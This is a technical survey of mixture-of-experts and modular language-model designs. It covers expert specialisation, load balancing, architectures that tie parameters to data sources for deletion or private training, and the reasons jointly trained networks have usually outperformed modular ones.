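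### Why balancing works against specialisation by subject

Suppose the four experts specialise perfectly in mathematics, code, French and law. If a batch of training text contains equal amounts of each, every expert gets a quarter of the tokens and the loss is 1, the lowest value in the table. If the batch contains only mathematics, one expert gets all the tokens and the loss is 4. The same specialisation can therefore get the lowest or the highest penalty, depending on the mix of text in the batch.

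In practice the batches were often too narrow. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that common training software computed the loss separately on each group of processors, which might hold only a few sequences, often from one source. The router therefore had to spread even a single page of code equally across all the experts. Qiu and colleagues instead combined the counts from all the processors before computing the loss. In a model with 15 billion parameters, this raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 48.1% to 54.3% and on general knowledge from 60.0% to 60.8%, though the score on a Chinese examination did not change. Some experts also began to handle a disproportionate share of the mathematics or the code.

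A control experiment supports their explanation by showing that the variety of the text made the difference rather than the amount. Qiu and colleagues computed the loss on the same number of tokens as in the narrow batch, but drew them at random from the whole large batch. Perplexity was 8.04, the same as with the full batch, compared with 8.17 for the narrow batch.

DeepSeek-V3 balances its experts mainly by another method. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says that its developers wanted to avoid the damage that a balancing loss can do to performance. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule. The router adds a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when it chooses, and after each step the training program adjusts the bias by a small amount $\eta$:

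$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar{n} - n_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received and $\bar{n}$ is the average. An expert with too many tokens becomes slightly less likely to get the next token. DeepSeek-V3 also keeps a very weak balancing loss within each sequence. Narrow batches are still a problem with the bias rule. Qiu and colleagues found that it also did much worse when it counted tokens over only a few sequences.

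Balancing over wider batches allows experts to specialise by subject but does not ensure it, because balancing is not the only obstacle. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which tasks were scattered across the experts with or without a balancing loss. Each task settled mainly on one expert only after the researchers added a loss that rewarded this, and accuracy stayed about the same. The standard model that Wang and colleagues compared with EMO also seems to have been balanced over large batches, but small groups of its experts still worked badly alone.

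### What experts specialise in

Studies of trained models disagree about what experts do, partly because they measure different things. Shazeer and colleagues looked at which words activated individual experts in a translation model. One expert responded to words about speed, such as "rapidly" and "swiftly", and another to the word "a" in phrases about importance or leadership, such as "plays a central role". These patterns combine grammar and meaning, and neither is a topic in the ordinary sense.

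Jiang and colleagues counted how often Mixtral used each expert on different kinds of text. The proportions were very similar for physics and mathematics papers, biology abstracts and philosophy texts. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems had slightly different proportions. The clearest patterns concerned syntax. For example, the tokens that indent lines of code always went to the same experts in the first and last layers.

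Similar counts for other models do show subject patterns. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, include DeepSeek-V3 and OLMoE, a small open research model, among these. They suspect that Mixtral is an exception because its experts began as copies of parts of an existing monolithic model. Using narrow batches for load balancing may be another reason. The unit of routing also matters. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) found weak topic specialisation when the router assigned whole sequences to experts and none when it assigned single tokens.

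Herbst and colleagues argue that experts don't specialize in subjects or simply process particular words. They gave a language model the 20 passages in which each expert had the most influence and asked it to describe the expert's job. It described one expert's job as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting formulas. A second language model used the descriptions to predict which new passages would activate each expert, and most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. In a further test, most of the experts they checked contributed strongly to the words their descriptions predicted.

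Their other main argument is weaker. Herbst and colleagues divided the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and found that experts looked far more specialised when the groups were smaller. They took this as evidence that each expert has a narrow role. But smaller groups nearly always raise this kind of score, because they can reveal differences that broad groups average out.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion, partly from the same model, OLMoE. It used a tool that breaks a network's activity into narrow features, found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with one narrow theme would have all 20 features in one group, while 20 random features would cover about 16.6 groups on average. Experts covered an average of 10.8 groups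 in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Even an expert that specialized in medicine might cover several groups, so one group is a harsh standard, but 11 is still closer to random than to a single theme.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that giving one expert unrelated jobs may even help. If chemistry and poetry rarely appear together, one expert can handle both with little interference. Two related jobs would interfere more, since both would often be needed at once.

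These results can all be right. Suppose an expert handles commas in every kind of text and also completes the names of chemicals, where its effect is strongest. Counting its tokens by subject would show little specialisation, because commas are everywhere. The passages it affects most would make it look like a chemistry expert, and the features that predict its use would reveal two unrelated jobs. A developer who deleted it to remove the model's knowledge of chemistry would also damage the model's handling of commas in all text.

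For each of nine types of text, Zhou and colleagues selected the 6.25% of neurons inside the experts that contributed most in each layer. Two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these neurons and samples of different types shared 15% to 24%, while random selections would share about 6%. Neurons therefore specialise by subject, but this specialisation does not follow the boundaries between experts. Depending on the model, 13% to 23% of the experts held an unusually large number of the neurons that mattered for only one type of text. These experts contained 66% to 83% of such neurons, and the router sent them more text of the matching type. But they also contained neurons for other subjects, so deleting them would remove more than one kind of knowledge.

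Even finding the experts that a subject needs is difficult. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick showed that routing depends on context as well as on the token. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" used similar experts in everyday and programming text in the first layer, but less similar ones in later layers. In some deep layers, the model used almost the same experts to read prompts on unrelated subjects, and experts it had hardly used while reading became important once it began to write. A developer who used activity on prompts to choose which experts to delete could easily delete the wrong ones.

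This makes it less surprising that only one of the six groups in Command A+ passed the removal test. Mixture-of-experts models have been very successful at saving compute and gaining adoption, usually without becoming separable. They save compute by running only a few experts on each token, and the amount saved is the same whether an expert has one job or a dozen unrelated ones.

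## Parts tied to particular data sources

Standard mixture-of-experts models rarely have separable parts because nothing in their training requires them. Other designs tie each part to known data, such as a subject, a publisher or a single article. A developer could then load only the parts a customer needs, use data that its owner won't hand over, or delete a source after training. The drawbacks depend mostly on how many parameters the parts share. Shared parameters learn from all the data, so they may keep some of a source's content after that source's part is deleted. Parts that share nothing are easy to delete, but each one has to learn grammar and common knowledge separately.

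### One expert for each labelled domain

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) replaced the feed-forward block in every layer of a transformer with eight experts, one for each source of text, including court opinions, medical papers, Reddit comments and product reviews. During training, every token in a document goes to the expert that matches the document's label, so the model needs neither a learned router nor a load-balancing loss. The attention layers and the embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens) learn from all eight sources.

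When new text has no domain label, the model estimates each domain's probability from how well each expert has predicted the text so far, then weights the experts by those probabilities.

With equal training time, the smallest DEMix model had an average perplexity of 17.8, compared with 19.9 for a monolithic network trained on the same balanced mixture of data. At the largest size, the monolithic network did nearly as well as the DEMix model, with a perplexity of 13.6 compared with 13.4, although it had 1.3 billion parameters and the DEMix model had 7 billion in total.

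Separating the domains hurt performance on some of them. When the largest model used only the expert that matched the label, its perplexity was 14.6 on general web pages and 13.3 on news, compared with 13.8 and 12.5 for an ordinary monolithic network. It did better than the monolithic network on computer science papers, at 12.2 compared with 13.5. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that web pages and news overlap with the other domains and so benefit from shared parameters. Mixing the experts recovered only part of the lost performance.

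They also ran the removal test on the smallest model. They switched off one expert at a time and compared the result with a model retrained with old books replacing the data from that expert's domain.

| Domain | Perplexity with its expert | Expert switched off | Retrained without the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| General web pages | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
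| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, switching off the expert produced about five sixths of the increase that retraining did. For medical papers it produced only about two thirds, so the rest of the network had probably learned a fair amount of medicine. Gururangan and colleagues say that removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the expert's domain, because the attention layers and embeddings were also trained on it.

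### Separate models with a common start

*Branch-Train-Merge* (Li, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) closed this gap by sharing no parameters between experts. Each expert is a complete language model. Training starts with a seed phase, in which one model learns from a mixture of text. The developers then make eight copies, and each copy trains on a single domain without exchanging information with the others. At the largest size tested, this second phase ran 33% more training steps per second than ordinary synchronised training.

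To predict the next word, the system takes a weighted average of the experts' predictions:

$$p(\text{word}) = \sum_j w_j\,p_j(\text{word}), \qquad w_j \propto \pi_j\,p_j(\text{text so far})$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that expert $j$ assigns, and $\pi_j$ is a starting estimate of how likely domain $j$ is. Suppose a medical and a legal expert start out equally likely, and they assign the text so far probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002. Their weights are then 0.8 and 0.2. If they assign the word "patient" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25.

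The seed phase is there to save the experts from each learning basic language separately. If it takes half of the compute and the eight experts divide the other half, each expert's weights have been through

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{8} = \frac{9}{16}$$

of all the training. Experts that start from random weights get only an eighth each, and spend part of it learning the same grammar as the other seven. The results for experts with 350 million parameters show what this costs:

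| Model | Perplexity on the eight training domains | On eight unfamiliar domains |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic network | 16.3 | 20.8 |
| Eight experts, no seed phase | 15.3 | 21.3 |
| Eight experts, with seed phase | 14.7 | 18.6 |

Experts that were not seeded with a common starting point still did well on their own subjects, but they did worse than a monolithic network on unfamiliar text. Developers can also average the parameters of seeded experts to get a single model of ordinary size. When Li and colleagues averaged unseeded experts, perplexity rose into the thousands.

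The seed phase brings back some of the problem with deletion, however, because every expert inherits what the seed learned. Li and colleagues varied the seed's training text and then removed the expert for each domain in turn. These are averages for small experts with 125 million parameters:

| Text used for the seed | Perplexity with all experts | Without the domain's own expert |
|---|---|---|
| All eight domains | 17.2 | 26.6 |
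| Wikipedia | 17.7 | 29.6 |
| JavaScript code | 19.2 | 32.8 |

The broadest seed produced the best model but the least complete removal. Even the JavaScript seed led to a slightly better model than monolithic training, which reached 19.8. A developer can therefore keep sensitive text out of the seed and still benefit from a shared starting point. Complete removal also requires that no other expert has trained on similar text.

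Li and colleagues later expanded the system to 64 domains. It matched a monolithic network of 1.3 billion parameters with about 40% of the training compute. But the 64 experts had 22.4 billion parameters in total, and running them all on every word would take a lot of compute. Using only the eight most relevant experts reduced accuracy very little.

### Putting the experts back together

A collection of separate models is awkward to improve further, since there is no single network to fine-tune. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues, 2024) therefore merged the experts into one network after training them. The experts were three copies of Llama-2 7B, one trained on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia. The copies forgot a good deal during this training. For example, the code expert's score on a trivia test fell from 58.5% to 29.9%.

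The feed-forward blocks of the three copies and the original model then became four experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Sukhbaatar and colleagues averaged all the other parameters, added a router, and trained the whole model on 80 billion tokens from all the sources. The average scores over five groups of tests were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 40.7 |
| Separate experts with mixed predictions, as in Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
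| Llama-2 7B, further trained as one piece on the same data | 44.5 |
| Four identical experts, trained jointly with slightly more compute | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 47.9 |

Branch-Train-MiX trains the experts separately first, which raised its score by only 0.6 points over joint training of a mixture-of-experts model. The main saving was in communication between processors, which let it train on twice as much text.

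Sukhbaatar and colleagues also conclude that the experts' specialisation only partly survives the final joint stage. With load balancing, the combined model sent many tokens in grade-school mathematics problems to the code expert and the original model. Without load balancing, it relied heavily on the mathematics expert and hardly used the code expert. Since every part can learn from every source in this stage, deleting an expert no longer reliably deletes its data. The stage also requires all the data to be in one place, which rules the method out for owners who won't share theirs.

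### Experts trained by data owners

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, found a way to join experts without the joint stage. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner would then take a copy of this model and follow the same steps:

1. Duplicate the feed-forward blocks, so that each layer has a public expert and a new one.
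2. Freeze the public expert and the attention layers.
3. Train the new expert on private data, along with a vector that tells the router which tokens suit it.
4. Hand over the expert and its vector, but not the data.

All the experts are trained alongside the same frozen model, which makes them compatible. To assemble the final router, a developer stacks the owners' vectors. During training, however, the router chooses only between each owner's expert and the public one, never between different owners' experts. Shi and colleagues therefore subtract a small amount from every private expert's score so that the router doesn't send it too many tokens. An optional last step adjusts the router using public text that resembles the private data.

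In a test with public text, mathematics, educational text and code, FlexOlmo scored 47.8 on average, compared with 36.9 for the public model and 43.4 for Branch-Train-Merge, the best of the earlier merging methods. Without the optional router adjustment, FlexOlmo scored 46.7, and leaving out training against the frozen public expert as well lowered the score to 38.8.

It is harder to measure how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart. A mixture-of-experts model trained on all four sets together scored 51.5, or 3.7 points more than FlexOlmo, but it used twice the compute. With the same compute as FlexOlmo and half the data, it scored 46.3, below FlexOlmo. Pooling the data therefore probably helps, but by less than 3.7 points. FlexOlmo also takes a lot of compute to run. The version with seven private sets has 37 billion parameters, 20 billion of them active on each token, compared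 with 7 billion for the public model.

Deletion is cleaner than in DEMix because the shared layers never train on private data. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on other tasks. Deletion is guaranteed to remove only what the model learned from the private copy of the data, so the model will still have any facts that also appear in the public text or in another owner's set.

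Some of an owner's data can also leak while its expert is in use. Shi and colleagues gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and had it generate ten continuations for each. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 1.6% for the mathematics expert alone and 0.1% for a model not trained on them. They advise owners of sensitive data to use training methods that give formal privacy guarantees.

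In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found that experts learned badly with frozen shared layers during post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. So they let the experts adjust more of these layers at each stage, and all of them during reinforcement learning, then averaged the experts' versions of the layers at the end. With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, the merged model scored 49.1 overall, against 50.5 for a monolithic model retrained on everything. Most individual scores were close, but the code score was ten points lower.

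In return, updates take less training. If a developer adds four equal-sized domains one at a time, retraining on everything each time means processing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domains' worth of data, while training separate experts means processing only 4. But once the shared layers contain an average of changes learned from every expert's data, removing an expert no longer removes everything the model learned from that expert's data. The model's score on safety tests rose from 74.9 to 94.0 when Morrison and colleagues added the separate safety expert, but anyone with access to the weights could presumably remove it.

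### One pool of experts for each document

All these methods require someone to choose the domains and label the data. EMO, the 2026 model whose experts for a single subject work well without the rest, requires only document boundaries. Wang and colleagues assumed that most documents stay on one subject, so they restricted all the tokens in a document to the same pool of experts.

The router first scores every expert for every token, as usual. It then averages the scores $p_t$ over the document's $T$ tokens and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the pool $\mathcal{D}$:

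$$\mathcal{D} = \text{Top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)$$

Take a document of two tokens, four experts, a pool of two and one active expert per token:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second token | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The pool contains only experts 1 and 2, so the second token goes to expert 2 instead of expert 4. Over many documents, this pushes experts useful for the same subject into the same pools.

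Load balancing over narrow batches works against this rule and made training unstable, so Wang and colleagues balanced over a much larger batch. They also varied the pool size at random for each document. A model trained only with pools of 32 experts worked well with 32 but worse with other numbers.

EMO has 14 billion parameters, activates 1 billion of them on each token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. One of its 128 experts processes every token, and the router chooses among the others. The table gives the full comparison with the standard mixture-of-experts model that Wang and colleagues trained on the same data.

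| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 13.9 | 12.0 |

Wang and colleagues describe the two as matching. The differences are small but may not be chance, since EMO was behind on the same four rows and ahead on the same one in shorter runs of 130 billion tokens.

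EMO can run in much less memory because its score drops by only about 1 point when it keeps a quarter of its experts and 3 points when it keeps an eighth. The standard model drops by 10 and 15 points. With only 8 experts left, the standard model responded to a simple question about hours of sleep by repeating "2005", while EMO correctly subtracted 6 from 9. Five examples of a task were enough to choose suitable experts.

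A developer can partly add this property to an existing model. Wang and colleagues took the standard model and applied the pool rule only in a final stage of 50 billion tokens. These are the MMLU scores:

| Experts kept | EMO | Standard model with the rule added late |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

EMO's small groups of experts do less well on questions that belong to no particular subject, where models of the same size trained from scratch beat them. This is a reasonable trade-off for specialisation, but a general assistant would still need most of the model. Replacing experts has also been only partly successful so far. When Wang and colleagues trained a group of 32 experts further and put it back, the full model improved but did not perform as well as the group did on its own.

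Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off the experts for gambling or biomedical knowledge in some settings. Their tests keep the experts for a subject and delete the others, so the removal experiment that matters for safety is still missing. EMO's training gives no strong reason to expect that switching off a subject's experts would cleanly remove that knowledge. Pool sizes were drawn evenly from 8 to 127, so the average document could use about half of the experts, and the attention layers and the always-active expert learned from every document.

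### A few neurons for each source

Giving every source its own expert becomes impractical when there are many sources. Each private expert in FlexOlmo adds over 4 billion parameters, which may be acceptable for seven publishers but not for Wikipedia's 6 million articles. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) solves this with models called NULLs, in which sources share neurons in different combinations.

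In each feed-forward block of their Wikipedia model, 500 backbone neurons are active for every article. Another 8,000 neurons, called sinks, form a common pool, and each article switches on 100 of them. A pseudo-random number generator picks the 100 using the article's title as its starting value, so the same title always gives the same neurons and the model doesn't need to store a list. The chance that any one of these sinks also belongs to a second article is 100 in 8,000, so two articles share on average

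$$100 \times \frac{100}{8{,}000} = 1.25$$

sinks. Even so, no sink belongs to one article alone. With 6 million articles, each sink serves about 75,000 of them.

No one specifies which facts go in the backbone and which go in the sinks. Ghosal and colleagues explain the division by interference. Suppose only one article mentions a certain battle. Both the backbone and that article's sinks start to learn about the battle, but training on every other article disturbs the backbone, while only a small fraction of the articles disturb any given sink. The sinks therefore learn the fact first. Little error is then left to correct, so the backbone stops learning the fact, and other updates gradually erase what it had learned. Facts that many articles repeat stay in the backbone because the repetition reinforces them.

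To delete an article, the developer stops the model from using that article's combination of sinks. The model then uses the sinks of the most similar remaining article. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions on a model with 1 billion parameters. They divided the probability of the right answer by the average probability of plausible wrong ones, and counted the model as knowing a fact if the ratio was above 1. After deletion, the ratios for facts found in several articles hardly changed, while most ratios for facts found only in the deleted article fell towards zero. The model could still answer some questions about the deleted article's unique facts, but so could a model retrained without the article, presumably by inference from related articles. Two common methods of unlearning, which adjust a finished model's weights to suppress the target, damaged the shared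 facts about as fast as the targeted ones.

In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues removed a whole topic. They trained a model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, treating the books as one source and dividing the web text into 5,000 clusters by topic. Given the opening words of the first book, the model wrote about Hogwarts and Madame Maxime. When the books' sinks were turned off, it wrote about a city council and predicted the books' text no better than a model that had never trained on them.

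The deletion held up against deliberate attempts to reverse it. Prompts optimised to extract the text worked no better on this model than on the one that had never seen the books. After fine-tuning on part of the books, both models learned the rest at about the same rate. By contrast, a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning recovered its knowledge of the books within ten training steps.

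On general benchmarks, the design cost nothing measurable:

| Test | NULLs | Standard transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, school science | 42.8% | 43.4% |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 53.0% | 51.0% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 64.3% | 64.5% |
| SciQ, science questions | 63.9% | 63.1% |
| Average | 56.0% | 55.5% |

This is encouraging but weak evidence. WinoGrande and PIQA offer two answers per question, so guessing would score 50%. A drop in performance that appears only in stronger models would also not show up in these results. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested models much larger than 1 billion parameters, or whether the separation persists after post-training.

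There is also a difference between blocking an article and erasing it. Blocking leaves the sinks' weights in place, so someone with a copy of the model and the article's title could work out the combination and switch it back on. A developer can instead set the weights of those 100 sinks to zero permanently, but other articles use them too. One such deletion costs every other article about 1.25% of its sinks, and after 55 deletions,

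$$(1 - 0.0125)^{55} \approx 0.50$$

so half of the pool would be gone. Permanent erasure therefore suits a few large sources better than a steady stream of requests about single articles.

### What the parts share

The designs differ mainly in what their parts share, which affects what the parts can learn from each other and how reliable deletion is.

| Design | Shared by all sources | Separate for each source | Joint learning lost |
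|---|---|---|---|
| DEMix | Attention and embeddings | Feed-forward blocks | Overlapping domains, such as news and web pages, do worse |
| Branch-Train-Merge | Only the seed's starting weights | A whole model | Everything after the seed phase |
| Branch-Train-MiX | Everything, in the final stage | Feed-forward blocks, until the final stage | Little, but the separation is unreliable |
| FlexOlmo | A frozen public model | Feed-forward blocks and a router vector | Private sets never train together, at a cost of up to 3.7 points |
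| EMO | Attention, one expert and overlapping pools | Nothing exclusively | Little, with small deficits on four of five groups of tests |
| NULLs | Attention and backbone neurons | A combination of sinks | None detected in small models |

Every design has a shared core, and even Branch-Train-Merge needs one at the start. The newer designs are better at controlling what the core learns. FlexOlmo freezes it before any private data arrives, and NULLs relies on interference to keep rare facts out. *CORTEX* (2026) leaves more of the decision to training, which determines how far each group of parameters in an ordinary network belongs to a shared module or to one of several domain modules.

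For dangerous knowledge, how the developer defines a source matters as much as the architecture. NULLs is designed to keep a fact that several articles mention, which is the right result when one publisher withdraws an article. But if the developer wants to remove knowledge of how to make a pathogen more infectious, and twenty papers describe parts of the method, deleting one of them achieves little. The developer would have to group all twenty as one source before training, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books. If the group left out a relevant paper, the backbone could learn from it the knowledge that was meant to stay in the sinks.

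## Why jointly trained networks usually won

Most of the modular designs so far either lost some accuracy by keeping their parts separate or gave up some of that separation to recover accuracy. There are at least six overlapping explanations for this. Some concern only accuracy, while others would apply to any network with separate parts, whatever its purpose.

### Sharing between tasks

When two tasks share parameters, data from one can improve the other. Suppose a network predicts a number with $y = wx + b$, where each task has its own $b$ but both use the same $w$. Task A has two examples, in which an input of 1 should give 5 and an input of 2 should give 7, so $w$ must be 2 and task A's $b$ must be 3. Task B has only one example, in which an input of 1 should give 6. Both $w = 6, b = 0$ and $w = 0, b = 6$ fit that example, but for an input of 3 they predict 18 and 6. With $w = 2$ from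 task A, task B's $b$ must be 4 and the prediction is 10. This is called transfer, and it helps if the two tasks have the same slope.

Now suppose task B has a second example, in which 2 should give 4. Task B's slope is then −2, and the best shared value is $w = 0$, which makes all four answers wrong by 1. Sharing the weight causes this interference, and separate weights would remove it.

A designer who separates two tasks has to guess which of these effects will be larger. In a big monolithic network, training can settle this for each parameter. Evidence from earlier designs suggests that blocking transfer hurts performance when tasks overlap. DEMix's separate experts did worse than a monolithic network on news and general web pages, but better on computer science papers.

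However, monolithic networks share less than this explanation implies. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to do two additions, $a + b$ and $c + d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. They then froze the weights and searched for the smallest set that could still do the first sum. An LSTM turned out to have learned addition twice, because deleting that set cut its accuracy on the first sum from 100% to 2% but left its accuracy on the second at 100%.

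They also trained a network on a series of tasks that differed only in how the pixels of handwritten digits were shuffled. A new first layer could have undone each shuffle so that the later layers could be reused, but the network hardly reused them until it ran out of spare weights. This second test froze old weights after every task, so it gives little evidence about joint training. The first test did use joint training, on two sums that were as alike as possible.

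Csordás and colleagues suggest that reusing a learned function is hard because the network would have to bring different inputs to the same place in the same format, and ordinary weights can't easily move data without also changing it. A monolithic network can avoid this problem by learning a second copy of the function. The copy takes up capacity and needs its own training data, but it doesn't reduce accuracy on familiar tasks.

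### Modules and routers that learn together

A modular network can't avoid the problem as easily, because it depends on its router. The router and the modules are hard to train together, as with the layouts of neural module networks, because each can learn well only if the other already works well.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, studied this problem with artificial data whose correct division they knew. In the simplest version, each example had two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a label $c$ that named one of several rules. Each rule combined the numbers in its own way:

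$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

For the inputs 4 and 5, the first rule gives 13 if $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and the second gives 11 if $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 3$. Mittal and colleagues compared four networks and gave the modular ones exactly as many modules as there were rules.

| Network | What sets each module's share of the output |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | No modules |
| Learned-modular | Each module's own confidence, based on the numbers and the label |
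| Label-routed | A small router that sees only the label |
| Perfectly routed | The label itself, with one module for each rule |

They trained about 20,000 networks, including versions built from attention and from recurrent layers, with between 2 and 32 rules. Besides accuracy, they measured collapse, which is the failure to use some modules, and specialisation. One measure of collapse looks at the least used module. With $R$ modules and $p(m)$ for the share of the work that goes to module $m$, it is

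$$C_W = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

One measure of specialisation asks how much the choice of module reveals about the rule $r$:

$$S_{\text{IMI}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}\right]$$

Both are 0 for an ideal network. Four equally common rules show why a designer needs both:

| How four modules handle four rules | Collapse | Lack of specialisation |
|---|---|---|
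| One module for each rule | 0 | 0 |
| Every module works equally on every rule | 0 | 1 |
| One module handles two rules, and another is never used | 1 | 0.25 |

The perfectly routed network usually performed best of the four. On classification tasks with the simplest type of network, it was the most accurate on 76%, the label-routed network on 18%, the learned-modular network on 6% and the monolithic network on none. Compared directly, the learned-modular network beat the monolithic one on 90% of these tasks. Across the whole study, though, its advantage over the monolithic network was often small, and monolithic networks sometimes did better when there were only a few rules.

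Perfect routing helped most when there were many rules, but learned routing collapsed more and specialised less in those same cases. Giving the router only the label, with no other input, helped just a little. Training did not find the perfect division, even though the learned-modular network could have represented it, as could a large enough monolithic network.

These conditions strongly favored modules. The data followed separate rules, every example was labeled with its rule, and the supply of examples was unlimited. A small advantage here could easily disappear on ordinary text, where nobody knows the rules. The difficulty of routing explains why modular networks achieved much less than they might have. But it cannot by itself explain why monolithic networks won elsewhere, because the monolithic network mostly lost in this comparison.

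Better training may help modules specialise. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) changes only the loss function, so that modules compete for use, and reports meaningful specialisation with no drop in accuracy. Its experiments are deliberately small and controlled, and do not show that a whole network can compute in this modular way.

### The bitter lesson

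Even a good division may not stay useful. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. In chess, many researchers tried to use the special structure of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. Sutton describes a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building in researchers' knowledge helps at first, but progress from this approach then levels off, while general methods keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

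Cheaper computation is not enough for this argument, because the hand-designed method can use it too. The designed method must also gain less from each increase. Suppose the error rates of two networks, in per cent, fall with compute $C$ as follows:

$$E_{\text{designed}} = 10\,C^{-0.1} \qquad\qquad E_{\text{general}} = 20\,C^{-0.2}$$

| Compute | Designed network | General network |
|---|---|---|
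| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 1,024 | 5% | 5% |
| 1,048,576 | 2.5% | 1.25% |

The general network starts with twice as many errors as the modular one and ends with half as many. If both exponents were 0.1, it would always make twice as many. The dispute is therefore partly about whether built-in structure changes the exponent.

Recent work on language models supports Sutton. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a model with 104 billion parameters needed a hand-designed reward to learn to structure its answers and check its own work. A model with a trillion parameters learned to do both without it. FiLM's win over neural module networks on CLEVR supports Sutton less than it seems to, because it came within the same year, too soon for cheaper computation to be the main reason.

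The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, disputing the idea that huge computing power can replace the design of specialised structure. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, summarises Brooks's main point as saying that search and learning succeeded only because people made clever choices about design and architecture. Sutton partly concedes this in his essay, where he says that modern vision networks still use convolution and certain invariances. Convolution builds in a human idea about pictures, that a feature can appear anywhere in them.

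A stronger reply uses measurements. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), which reviews this debate, cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms. Some of these networks have a physical symmetry built in, such as the fact that rotating a molecule rotates the forces on its atoms. The scaling exponent did depend on the architecture, and the networks with the built-in symmetry kept their advantage as they grew. But that symmetry holds exactly, whereas a human division of language or vision into subtasks is at best roughly right, so a larger network can gain more from not being held to it.

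Other critics think the lesson holds only in familiar conditions. According to *The Illusion of Replacement*, Goyal and Bengio hold that systematic generalisation needs built-in assumptions that scale does not supply. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) also argues that raw computation wins when data is plentiful and conditions are stable, while simple methods with built-in knowledge win when conditions shift. Neither side has tested its view very thoroughly, and *The Illusion of Replacement* criticises the debate for proceeding mostly "by assertion and isolated demonstration".

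Sutton's argument also applies to some modular designs more than others. He objects to building in what people have discovered, and recommends building in only the means of discovery. Mixture-of-experts models roughly follow this advice, because their designers choose the number of experts and let training determine what each one does. They spread widely, while neural module networks, whose designers specified a job for every module, did not. On this reading, the bitter lesson counts against human-chosen divisions of labour and has little bearing on modules in general.

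### Hardware, software and know-how

Sutton treats computation as a single resource that keeps getting cheaper, but some operations have become cheaper much faster than others. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* is about research ideas that win because they suit the available hardware and software, rather than because they are better than their rivals. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply large, dense matrices, which is most of what a monolithic network does. A modular network that sends each input along its own path breaks this work into small, irregular pieces.

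The tools were clearly unsuitable in the capsule trial at Google, where compilers could not produce fast enough code. Mixture-of-experts models avoided this problem. Their designers made every expert the same size and balanced the load between processors, so each processor still had large, regular multiplications to do. This kind of modularity could spread because it suited the hardware, but it did not require experts to have meaningful roles.

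Know-how has a similar effect. Amer and Maul observed in 2019 that monolithic networks had attracted so much research that practitioners could draw on a large body of theory and practical tricks. Modular networks had no such body of knowledge, so fewer people used them, and fewer people then worked out the tricks. This account is plausible, but we can't know how the last 15 years would have gone if researchers had divided their effort differently.

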